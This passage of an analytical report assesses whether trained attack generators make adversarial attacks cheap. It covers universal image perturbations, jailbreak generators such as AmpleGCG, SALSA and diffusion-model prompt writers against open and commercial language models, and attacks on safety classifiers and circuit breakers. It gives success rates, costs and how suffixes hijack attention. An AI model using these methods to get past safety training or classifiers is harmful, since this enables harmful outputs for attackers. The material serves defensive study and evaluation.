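Real hardened models fall well short of this. The classifier that Dong and colleagues trained with a generator was 87.8% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 94.8% for an unhardened one, and attacks still fooled it about half the time. With those figures in the same comparison, hardening would be worthwhile only if more than about 12% of inputs were attacks. If a successful attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

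Hardening also makes training take more computation. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of normal training, though Dyrmishi and colleagues cite eight to ten times. Whichever figure is right, a generator that halves the computation needed for adversarial training makes a modest difference.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed published attacks described as realistic, most of them from a list kept by the research organization MITRE. They found some that would not achieve what a real attacker wants, some that a company could largely prevent by means outside machine learning, and some that academics had carried out without malice and that had no obvious criminal use. For many evasion attacks, they recommend limiting what a prediction can trigger or having people audit it. They make exceptions for frequent or unusually damaging attacks, such as loan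 fraud in which the money disappears abroad.

### Old behaviour and old prices

One objection is that all this evidence comes from a time when searching for attacks took a lot of resources. Criminals who cropped images may have done so because they lacked the skill or computing power for anything better. In Florêncio and Herley's inequality, a fall in c can turn an attack that nobody attempts into one that many people attempt. Raff and colleagues treat p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as a fact about a company's business, but it depends partly on the cost of attacking. If attacks make up 1% of a company's inputs and attackers start sending ten times as many, the share rises to 9.2%. The loss of accuracy worth accepting then rises from just under one percentage point to almost nine.

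The finding that attackers don't compute gradients is also weak evidence about whether they would use generators, because someone who buys a generator and samples from it doesn't compute gradients either, and needs no more skill than someone using an image editor. The July 2026 essay adds that many people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not have started, because the models have not yet been useful enough to them.

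This reply doesn't apply where simple tactics still work, because a generator can't be much cheaper than a tactic that is already almost free. As long as cropping an image gets a phishing page past the filter, a criminal has no use for a generator that does the same job. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide for systems that simple tactics still defeat, but a poor one for the models on which FAR.AI's recombined jailbreaks all failed, because an attacker there has to find a better method or buy one.

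## Does a generator keep the strength of the search? Evidence from images

If a generator succeeds far less often than the search it replaces, attackers still have to search, and the cost margin remains. The amortization gap makes some loss of success likely, but the size of that loss has to be measured. Researchers have measured it for images since about 2017, usually allowing one attempt per image. Their results range from heavy losses to cases where the generator did better than the search.

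### One change for most photographs

A universal perturbation is the extreme case of amortization, because once the attacker has the pattern, attacking a new image takes one addition per pixel. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed such patterns for six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They built each pattern from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others.

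The patterns changed the classifiers' answers for between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test photographs, though no pixel moved by more than 10 steps on a scale of 255. A separate search for each picture can fool an undefended classifier every time, as Dong and colleagues' search did on smaller pictures. If the same is true of these classifiers, using a single pattern lowers the attacker's success rate by between 6 and 22 percentage points. The one-time work of building a pattern can also be small. For one classifier, a pattern built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per category, changed more than 30% of the answers.

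Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each pattern on the five classifiers it was not made for, where it changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the answers. When they recomputed a pattern with the photographs in a different order, the new pattern hardly resembled the first, so a defender who learns to recognize one pattern still has to deal with the others.

### Generators that look at each picture

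Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generator networks to alter a picture so that a classifier would give it a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, average success rates ranged from 61.8% to 95.9%, depending on the generator's design and on how strongly training discouraged visible changes. On ImageNet, 20 generators attacked one of the best classifiers of the time, and their success rates on 1,000 photographs ranged from 0% to 92.1%. Training a generator took hours, while training the classifier took weeks. Each new attack took one pass through the generator, with no further access to the target.

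These results don't show how much strength the generators lost, because Baluja and Fischer did not run a search on the same pictures. Their generators also had no fixed limit on how much they could change a picture. Two of the ImageNet designs added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, which amounts to a universal perturbation.

Transfer to other classifiers was weak. A generator that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its own target succeeded on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised its success against the two left out of training, from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other.

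A year later, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network trained to distinguish altered pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator towards less noticeable changes. Their generator produced 1,000 altered pictures in under a hundredth of a second, while a search took more than three hours to produce as many. The search therefore took at least 10.8 seconds per picture, so on the same hardware the generator would make up for an hour of training within 334 pictures. On undefended classifiers, the generator succeeded on 98.3% of digits in one test and on all 100 ImageNet-style photographs in another, so a search could have done little better.

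Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) made a closer comparison in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a network to produce universal patterns and tested these under the same limits as the patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. With a limit on the total size of the change, the network did better on two classifiers (93.9% against 90.3%, and 94.9% against 84.5%) and worse on a third (79.5% against 88.5%). Here the generator was about as strong as the search, but both had the easier task of finding one pattern for all photographs.

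Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that adapt the change to each photograph in 0.28 milliseconds. A well-known search took several minutes per photograph, but they did not compare the two methods' success rates. Oddly, their adaptive generator fooled the VGG-16 classifier on 80.8% of photographs, while their universal pattern fooled it on 83.7% under the same limit. A generator that takes the photograph as input could still output the universal pattern every time, so the best possible one can't do worse. Part of the amortization gap must therefore come from imperfect training rather than from a limit on what a generator can learn.

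### Models that describe pictures

Later work moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many of these models process images with a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Because they share this component, an attack on it may work on models the attacker has never seen.

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator that takes any target picture and produces a faint pattern. Adding the pattern to an unrelated photograph is meant to make a model respond as if it had been given the target picture. The up-front training took much more computation than in the earlier studies. The generator was trained on three data-centre processors with about 940 million pictures, counting repeats, and then needed further training for each task.

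Zhang and colleagues tested the generator on two commercial models from 2024, using 100 target pictures. It succeeded on 31% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini, while the best of six search attacks succeeded on 5% and 28%. The standard was loose, since an attack counted as a success if the model called the target's caption even partly relevant to the altered photograph.

The generator's lead may not come from replacing the search, because the version tested on the commercial models had also learned from two extra image models. In a test of whether a model matched altered photographs with statements about the target pictures, this version scored 44.8% and the best search scored 24.8%. Without the extra models, the generator scored 17.5%. In another test, on matching pictures with captions, the generator still led without them, but its lead fell from about 15 points to about 5.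 The searches might have gained from the extra models too.

*VisInject* (2026) describes a system that uses the published AnyAttack generator without retraining it, which makes that step "essentially free per new clean photo". The paper also notes that the generator can imitate a target picture but cannot make a model produce a chosen phrase. An attacker who needs particular words still has to search for them, which takes as much work as before.

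Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) returned to universal patterns in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looking for a single pattern that would work across photographs, CLIP models and tasks such as captioning and answering questions. They developed patterns against pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP models, and transfer improved as the pool grew. Each step used only a few models from the pool, which kept the computation down. A larger pool may still require more computation up front, but applying the finished pattern takes one addition per pixel however many models were used to develop it. The team has published a collection of patterns.

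Huang and colleagues note that such attacks do not send large numbers of suspicious queries to the target, so a defence that monitors for repeated trials has nothing to detect until the finished attack arrives.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) directly compares generators with a search, though on time series instead of pictures. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a household's electricity use over a day. The paper tests a ten-step search and two generators trained on the goal against three kinds of classifier on three small public datasets. One generator makes its changes in a single pass, and the other over several. The table shows the share of test series for which each attack changed the classifier's answer.

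| Dataset and classifier | Search | One pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
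| Strawberry, PatchTST | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The one-pass generator beat the search on three of the nine targets, and averaged 71% compared with 80% for the search. The real gap is probably larger, because each generator figure is the best result from several network designs. The first row is also poor evidence for generators. A one-step attack reached 36.1% on that target, so the ten-step search must have worked unusually badly there.

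Baronov and colleagues also trained generators by imitation. They ran the search once on the training series, stored the changes it found, and trained a "student" to reproduce them. They write that a perfect student "inherits the fooling rate of the teacher and cannot exceed it".

A student that copies the search perfectly and gives one output per input can only match the search's success rate. If the search fools a classifier on 80 of 100 series, the student fools it on the same 80. But real students make errors, and an error can turn a failed attack into a successful one, so the search's success rate isn't a ceiling for them. One student design beat the search on two of the three Strawberry classifiers. More often, errors lowered the success rate, especially on GunPoint, which has only 50 training series.

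Allowing several samples per input weakens the ceiling further. Suppose the search gives one answer per input and succeeds on 80% of inputs, while each new candidate from a student works with probability 0.3. If the tries are independent and all inputs are equally vulnerable, the student succeeds on 30% of inputs after one try, 83% after five and 97% after ten.

The search can also try again from a different starting point. If the student copies the search's whole range of answers perfectly, the two have the same success rate for the same number of tries, so the search's success rate is again a ceiling on the student's. But if one run of the search costs as much as 1,000 samples from the student, the student gets 1,000 tries for the price of one. It can then succeed far more often for the same money, even though each try is no more likely to work.

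More tries don't help a student that copies the search perfectly on inputs where none of the search's possible answers work. A student can break those inputs only by proposing changes that the search never would. The jailbreak generator of Rajput and Subramanyam seems to have done this, since a hundred of its samples succeeded more often than a hundred strings from its training set. The students in *GENADA* always give the same output for the same series, so repeated tries would not help them.

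A generator trained on the goal has no teacher to copy, so its ceiling is the best permitted change. Baronov and colleagues offer a theorem on how close it comes. If the output is never further than η from the best change and training has converged, they bound the average shortfall in the target's loss by

L × η² / 2,

where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can vary. Halving the error would then cut the bound to a quarter. But their proof uses an upper limit on the generator's loss where it needs a lower one, and the bound is too optimistic for a generator with a lasting error. Suppose the loss equals the change δ, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The best change is 1. A generator that can get no closer than 0.9 falls short by 0.1, yet the slope never varies, so L is zero and the formula allows no shortfall at all. Strong attacks often use their full allowance, as the best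 change does here, and the shortfall may then shrink only in proportion to η.

### Hardened classifiers

Nearly all of these results are for models that were not trained to resist attacks. Such training also weakens the search, which leaves less room for a gap between the search and the generator. When Dong and colleagues tested models trained this way, the two were almost equally strong.

Training a classifier to resist universal patterns helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained one classifier on photographs altered with ten different patterns, then computed a new pattern against the retrained classifier. The new pattern still changed 76.2% of its answers, compared with 93.7% before the extra training.

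Xiao and colleagues tested their generator on hardened classifiers in two ways, and it beat the search in both. In the first, they developed attacks against undefended classifiers and tried them on hardened versions. On digits, the generator succeeded 5.6% to 18.7% of the time and the search 1.9% to 4.6%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the generator succeeded 13.9% to 29.5% of the time and the search 7.6% to 21.4%. Neither attack was adaptive, so this comparison measures only how well each one transfers.

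In the second test, the attacks had full access to a hardened digit classifier that other researchers had published as a challenge. The classifier got 11.1% of digits wrong under the generator's attack and 8.3% under the strongest search tested. A search with full access and enough time should do at least as well as a generator, because it can find any change the generator outputs. The searches must have stopped too early or got stuck, and Xiao and colleagues don't report how much computation they used on this classifier. Weak searches may therefore explain much of the generator's lead.

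In both cases the classifier still got almost nine in ten digits right. Its protection came mainly from the small number of damaging changes within the permitted limits, and making attacks easier to find doesn't increase that number. The cost margin, by contrast, protects a system with many weaknesses that take a lot of work to find.

The protection applies only within the permitted limits. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) attacked five digit classifiers that came with mathematical proofs of robustness. One proof guarantees that, for 94.2% of test digits, changing each pixel by up to a tenth of the pixel range cannot fool the classifier. The team's generator draws new digits instead of altering existing ones. Each of ten generated digits differed from every training digit by at least 84% of the range in at least one pixel, so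 the proof does not apply to them.

People shown digits that had fooled this classifier recognized the intended digit in 80% of cases, compared with 90% for a classifier without protection. An earlier search by Song and colleagues had a success rate of 88.8%, which Dunn and colleagues consider roughly comparable.

According to the paper, their generator is 400 to 2,000 times as fast as that search, but this figure is based on the number of passes through the networks, not measured time. The search needs 100 to 500 rounds of four passes each, and the generator needs one pass. The count leaves out training and the generated digits that failed to fool the classifier, which the team discarded before asking people to judge the rest.

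Dunn and colleagues then tried to train a classifier to withstand their generator. In each round they retrained the generator against the latest classifier, added 80,000 of its digits to the training data, and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. A newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time, even about 30 rounds later. The search by Song and colleagues soon stopped working under similar training, because the image model it searches never changes. The generator lasted longer than the search, but each version was useful only briefly, and every round added the cost of retraining.

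### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave a generator and a search the same total computation, and the usual ways of judging attacks don't require it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 50 papers, most of them on attacks that use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. It proposes judging every attack by its success rate, transfer, number of queries, ability to evade defences and, for text, how natural it looks. None of these measures includes the computation spent on training.

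Work on searches offers a better precedent. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) describes a search for whole regions of damaging inputs and tests it on both ordinary and hardened image classifiers. The search relies on a helper model to predict where to look. In the trials on mathematical test functions, the queries used to correct the helper's predictions counted against the same fixed budget as the search itself. A generator's training could count in the same way.

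Suppose an attacker has a total budget B for n pictures, and training a generator costs F. A search can then spend B/n on each picture, while the generator has

(B − F)/n

left for sampling. With 200 processor-hours for 10,000 pictures, a search gets 72 seconds per picture. If training takes 100 hours, the generator gets 36 seconds per picture, enough for a great many samples. With 1,000 pictures and the same 72 seconds for each, the whole budget is 20 hours and doesn't cover the training.

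A decisive test would repeat this calculation for several values of n, against the most robust image models now available, and allow both attacks the same changes to each picture. The search could restart freely, and the generator could draw as many samples as its share of the budget allowed. If the search did better for every number of pictures that attackers realistically have, generators would not have removed the cost margin for those models. If the generator did better from a few thousand pictures upward, the margin would remain only against attackers with fewer targets, and only until somebody published the generator.

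## Do cheap attacks reach current language models?

Many of the remarkable results for trained generators against language models come from small open models released in 2023. Deployed commercial models have usually had more safety training, and the company may also run a separate classifier over the conversation and close suspicious accounts. A generator that works only on old, unguarded models doesn't reduce the cost of attacking protected ones, however little it costs to use.

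### What AmpleGCG cost

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) builds a generator from the results of GCG, the search mentioned earlier that uses a language model's internals to guide its changes. GCG adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request and keeps the string with the best score, which measures how likely the target is to comply. Liao and Sun found that the score predicts success poorly and that GCG discards many strings that work. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, the best-scoring strings succeeded 20% of the time. When they tried every string the search had considered, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. They then trained a language model on the successful strings to write new ones for any request.

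The table shows the paper's main test, on 100 requests to the same model. The times are how long it took to produce the strings on one graphics processor. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase and a second model also judged it harmful. No outside classifier was present.

| Method | Strings tried per request | Success | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, best string only | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
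| Separate searches, all strings | about 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| One shared search, best string only | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| One shared search, all strings | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| Generator | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| Generator | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The generator took six minutes instead of 122 hours, making it about 1,200 times faster, and it succeeded far more often. But the separate searches did so badly partly because Liao and Sun took 56 of the 100 requests from a group on which separate searches had already failed, so those searches could succeed on 44 at most. In the larger collection of 445 requests that supplied the 56, separate searches had succeeded on 318, or 71%. The generator succeeded on 96% of the 56 hard requests within 100 attempts, so it did much better than the searches it learned from. The shared search, with all its strings kept, succeeded on 80% of them.

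The six-minute figure also excludes the searches that supplied the generator's training examples. Liao and Sun ran these searches on all 445 requests. If each took 1.22 hours, the average in the test, the total was about 540 processor-hours. This estimate is probably low because it excludes training the generator and finding out which strings worked. If each search again produced 192,000 strings, there were about 85 million to try on the target.

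The generator needs 540 hours of initial computation, so it starts to save time over separate searches at about the 446th request. It never saves time over a shared search, which looks for strings that work on many requests at once. After six hours, the shared search had produced 257 strings that anyone could add to a new request without further computation, which is already a form of amortization. With 257 attempts per request, the shared strings succeeded on 94% of requests and the generator on 99%, so the generator used about 90 times as much initial computation to succeed on five more requests in every hundred. Its more important advantage may be that it keeps producing new strings, whereas a defender could block a fixed list of 257 by look-up.

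### Falling costs, newer targets

Liao and Sun had less success with OpenAI's commercial models. They trained a version of the generator on strings developed against four open models and allowed it 200 attempts on each of 50 requests. It succeeded on 92% of the requests against the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, but on only 6% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The GPT-4 version was older but much harder to break, so a model's age is only a rough guide to how well it is protected.

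In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained an improved version of the generator on about a hundred times as many strings. Under a stricter test, in which two automatic judges had to agree, the original generator's success on Llama 2 within 200 attempts fell from 99% to 90%, while the new one reached 95%. On GPT-4, the new generator succeeded on six requests (12%), compared with three (6%) for the original.

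The generator almost completely failed against a version of Llama 2 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's processing when harmful content begins to form. With 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on none of the 100 test requests. Kumar and colleagues then tried all 520 requests in the full collection, including those used for training, and it succeeded on ten. Only 65 of roughly 104,000 strings worked. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues later got past circuit breakers every time, so the failure reflects the generator's weakness as well as the defence's strength.

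An attacker may not need to train anything. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write many continuations of each harmful request. Their attack, LIAR, took 37 seconds to set up, compared with 22 hours for AdvPrompter, the trained generator by Paulus and colleagues. Within 100 attempts, LIAR succeeded on 79% of requests on average across six models, and AdvPrompter on 87%. Training made a bigger difference on GPT-4.1, where AdvPrompter succeeded on 62% of requests and LIAR on 37%.

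Those rates probably greatly overstate the attack's success, because Beetham and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases in roughly the first 30 tokens of an answer. They acknowledge that added text can change the meaning of a request, so a model that answered a harmless question instead would count as broken. They also write that LIAR needs so many queries that it suits safety testing better than real attacks.

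*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) also used an existing model to generate attack prompts. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so it can propose a prompt to fit a given answer. With 2,000 attempts per request, its prompts got harmful answers to every request from three ordinary open models, and to 88% to 100% of requests from three versions of Llama 3 hardened in different ways. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as harmful.

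GPT-4o, from 2024, was the newest model attacked with SALSA, Rajput and Subramanyam's generator. Within 100 attempts, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests with GPT-4o and 99% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. A safety classifier was used to identify which answers broke the rules.

The table compares results on each study's most advanced commercial target.

| Study | Target | Attempts | How success was judged | Success |
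|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sun | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 200 | Several automatic judges and a manual check | 6% |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 200 | Two automatic judges | 18% |
| Lüdke and colleagues | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100 | One automatic judge | 53% |
| Beetham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 100 | No refusal phrase | 37% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | GPT-4o (2024) | 100 | One automatic judge | 45% |

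All five teams attacked OpenAI's models from outside, so their results don't separate a model's own refusals from any screening around it. The success rates are also not a ranking, since the same attack can score very differently on the same model. In Rajput and Subramanyam's own tests on GPT-4o, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% or 22% of requests within 100 attempts, depending on which open models its training strings came from.

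The GPT-5 result is the hardest to dismiss as outdated, because the model was only a few months old when the study first appeared. Lüdke and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have made it easier to break. On GPT-5, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded 13% of the time, and GCG strings developed on an open model succeeded 4% of the time. Lüdke and colleagues did not run a search directly against GPT-5 in this test, so it compares a generator with transferred searches rather than with the best possible search.

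### How much the speed is worth

SALSA's most impressive speed-up is over another generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, which needed 3.46 seconds to write 100 strings. SALSA needed 0.04, about 85 times less. But the attacker still has to send the strings to the target and read the answers. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, timed every stage of a similar attack on a small open model. Writing a prompt took 0.27 seconds, and the other stages, mainly the target's answer and the judging, took another second. At that rate, the other stages take 100 seconds for 100 attempts however fast the generator is, so replacing AmpleGCG-Plus with SALSA would shorten the whole attack by about 3%.

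Speed-ups over search are much larger, but they vary with how researchers ran the search. A GCG search run separately for each request took about 73 minutes in Liao and Sun's test and about six minutes in Rajput and Subramanyam's. The models and settings differed, but a generator 1,200 times as fast as the first search would be only about 100 times as fast as the second.

SALSA's generator produces strings without taking the request as input. The strings are meant to work on any request, so they can be reused, like those from the shared search in *AmpleGCG*.

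### Many attempts and a fallible judge

Allowing more attempts gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report success on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts and 99.4% after 512, even if the target never gives a harmful answer. Limbach and colleagues point out that at large numbers of attempts, a success rate may mostly measure the judge's errors. In their check, automatic judging overestimated success by up to 213%, which would turn a true rate of 20% into a reported 63%.

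Results for the diffusion-model attack show how much success rates can vary with test conditions. Lüdke and colleagues reported 100% success against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. When Limbach and colleagues ran the attack on the same 100 requests and the same kind of defence, it succeeded on about 29%. They allowed 512 attempts instead of 2,000, and required a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5 from the same judge. They also used a different diffusion model and had found a bug in the original attack code, which its authors have since fixed. It's unclear how much each difference contributed to the lower success rate.

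To correct their own results, Limbach and colleagues had one of the team label a sample of the answers that the judge had flagged, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. This gives an estimate p of the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. For a request with K flagged answers, they put the chance that at least one is harmful at

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 0.3, a request with one flagged answer counts as 30% broken, and a request with ten counts as 97% broken. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge wrongly flags all ten answers because of the same harmless phrase, the true chance that the request was broken may be close to 30%, so the corrected rates can still be too high.

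Answers correctly judged "harmful" can still differ in how useful they would be. The generators SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both scored 100% on Mistral-7b. Four researchers rated 40 of the model's answers that the automatic judge had marked as successes, half obtained with each generator. On average, they rated the SALSA answers 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness and the AmpleGCG-Plus answers 3.79.

### Why one string can break many requests

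Reusable strings are possible because a language model, just before it writes its first word, combines information from all the text it has received through a mechanism called attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies what GCG strings do at that moment. The same researchers released the strings that SALSA learned from.

They produced 1,200 strings for Gemma 2, a small open model, and tried them on 741 requests. Although they developed each string on a single harmful request, most worked on more than 2% of the 741, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

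In the successful attacks, the added string dominated the information the model gathered before answering. Its influence was more than 1.5 times that of other kinds of added text, including human-written jailbreaks, and the harmful request contributed very little. The strings that dominated most strongly also tended to work on the most requests. This makes sense because changing the request matters less when the request has little influence on the model.

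Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether this influence causes the jailbreak. When they blocked the flow of information from the string to the last positions before the answer, nearly all the successful attacks failed. When they copied the model's internal activity at those positions from a successful attack into a failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. A defence that suppresses the effect cut these strings' success rate by at least half and made the model only slightly less useful. The diffusion model's prompts read like ordinary language, so they may work differently.

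This explains how a string can work across different requests on the same model. Lüdke and colleagues explain transfer between models differently. Language models train on much of the same text, so they learn largely similar associations between prompts and answers. A generator that has learned those associations can find prompts that work on models it has never had access to.

They turn this into a bound. Let α be the chance that one prompt from the generator works on the target. Then

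α ≥ q − ε,

where q is the chance that a prompt drawn from the shared patterns would work with some room to spare, and ε is at least the total variation distance between the generator and those patterns. The room to spare has to cover the difference between the target and the shared patterns. If q is 2% and ε is 1%, each attempt has at least a 1% chance, and 100 independent attempts have at least a 63% chance. If ε is 2% or more, the bound guarantees nothing. Like Rajput and Subramanyam's bound, it is informative only when the distance is very small.

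Predictions from the idea behind it do hold up. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models and found that those trained on more text succeeded on more requests against the hardened targets. Attackers may therefore get better generators as ordinary models improve, without paying for the improvement. Versions further trained to answer questions were poor at generating attacks, so the team suggests that developers release only those versions. The idea also predicts that safety training should make transfer harder, because it moves a model away from the shared patterns. Hardened targets did need more attempts.

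### Old generators and newly trained ones

Limbach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether results from 2024 carry over to newer models. They tested AmpleGCG, the GCG search, the diffusion-model attack and a new generator of their own on open models released after Llama 2. Their generator starts as a diffusion model and learns from a judge's scores which of its prompts work better, using only the target's answers. They trained it on 60 requests, and the table shows success on 40 others, with 512 attempts each and a required score of 0.8. The detector is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a refusal.

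| Target | GCG search | AmpleGCG | Diffusion model, no extra training | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 25% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with detector | cannot run | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and detector | cannot run | 0% | 20% | 57% |

AmpleGCG's success rate fell from 99% on Llama 2 to 0% on the next version, Llama 3, which came out in the same month as the AmpleGCG paper. Stricter judging probably explains part of the fall, but not all of it, since the new generator scored 80% under the same judge.

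Newer models were not safe from generators, because a generator trained with feedback from the new target succeeded on most requests. It also did better than the search on every target where both could run. Results on old models are therefore poor evidence that a particular generator still works, but better evidence that someone willing to pay for new training can build one that works.

The detector lowered the new generator's success rate by 32 percentage points on Qwen and by 15 on the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. It also stopped the GCG search, because GCG has to calculate how each change affects the output and can't do that through the detector. Adding an outside classifier can therefore push attackers from searches towards generators, which need only the final answer.

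### A 2026 model behind a classifier

Limbach and colleagues also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost reasoning model from 2026, as its provider offers it to customers. A content classifier of undisclosed design screens the traffic, and the team saw it reject requests during the experiments. With 128 attempts per request, the untrained diffusion model succeeded on 27.5% of requests and an earlier trained attacker on 22.5%. The new generator succeeded on 85% after training on GLM and on 92.5% after training only on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used the 40 held-out requests, in which case the last two results differ by three requests.

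These are the automatic judge's figures. According to Limbach and colleagues, success remained high after the correction based on human labels.

The version trained on Qwen matters most for the cost margin because an attacker can do all of the training on a private copy of an open model, without feedback from GLM and where GLM's provider can't see it. The provider can then notice only the attack attempts themselves, up to 128 per request. Limbach and colleagues have also released trained models, so other people can avoid the fixed cost of training.

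Transfer doesn't always work this well. In tests on open models, generators transferred best between targets that were about equally hard to break, and those trained on weakly protected models were ineffective against strongly protected ones. The success on GLM may mean that its protection was not much stronger than Qwen's. This result shows that a generator can get through a current model and a classifier together, but a different classifier might have stopped it.

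The team had first considered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended the team's account during preliminary experiments, even though the team had a research grant for this kind of testing, and for similar reasons they did not attack Anthropic's models. As a result, none of the studies described here reports a generator's success rate against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models on which FAR.AI's recombined jailbreaks failed.

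The suspension is slight evidence about the cost of attack. Lüdke and colleagues, an overlapping group at the same university, had earlier sent GPT-5 about 10,000 prompts for each attack they tested, under another OpenAI research grant. OpenAI may have become quicker to act since then, but one suspended account can't establish that. A criminal whose account was suspended would lose no grant but would need a new account.

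Developers can also use these generators to train more robust models. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models to refuse prompts written by a diffusion model made them substantially more robust than earlier methods did. Lüdke and colleagues agree that this training greatly reduces the success of their attack. A new generator trained against such a model would be a harder test.

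### A test that would settle the question

To find out whether these attacks work on a leading current model, somebody would have to run a newly trained generator against the model with all its safeguards in place, including classifiers and account monitoring. Outside researchers can't easily do this without losing access. A developer could do it, as could a government institute or independent evaluator with the developer's permission.

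The test should count training toward the generator's total budget and give a search the same budget, as in the comparison proposed for images. People who know the subject should check whether the answers would help an attacker. After the developer updates the safeguards, the testers should try the same generator again and measure how much effort it takes to repair.

Above all, they should record how many failed attempts the developer catches and what each catch costs the attacker. For example, if 53% of requests break within 100 independent attempts, as in the GPT-5 result, the average attempt succeeds at least 0.75% of the time, or at most about 130 failures per success. If the developer caught one failure in ten and each catch cost the attacker a $5 account, a success could cost up to $65, even with a free generator. If the developer caught none, a success would cost little more than the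 queries.

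## Does cheap generation work when the file must still run? Evidence from malware

An altered malicious program must still run and do what it did before, whereas a jailbreak can be gibberish and still work, and an altered photograph only has to look right. A generator that produces thousands of files a minute saves an attacker little if most of them crash, or if finding the ones that crash takes longer than generating the whole batch.

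Most of the research concerns static detectors, which classify a file without running it. Many studies attack one of two public ones, EMBER or MalConv. EMBER, from 2018, uses decision trees to score a numerical summary of the file. MalConv is a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes.

### Changing the description and changing the file

A detector like EMBER turns a file into a list of numbers, such as its size and various counts, and then scores the list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why an attacker who finds a list with a harmless score must still make a program that matches it. In an image the numbers are the pixels, so the attacker can change them directly, but no general procedure turns a list of numbers back into a program.

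The attacker therefore has to edit the program and see what happens to the numbers. If the original list is x and the attacker wants x + δ, the edited file gives

x + δ + η,

where η stands for side effects, the extra changes that keep the program valid. Suppose a detector flags every file that scores above 0, and a malicious file scores 3. A change that lowers the score by 4 would get the file through at −1. If the side effects add 2, the file scores 1 and the detector still flags it.

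Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a file can exist only if an attack exists on the numbers the detector computes from it. The best possible success rate on the numbers is therefore an upper limit for real files. The reverse holds if the attacker can make every permitted change to the numbers by editing the file, which is seldom possible with software. The edited program should look plausible to an analyst and survive any clean-up the defender applies before scoring. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so researchers must rely on tests.

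### MalGAN built no files

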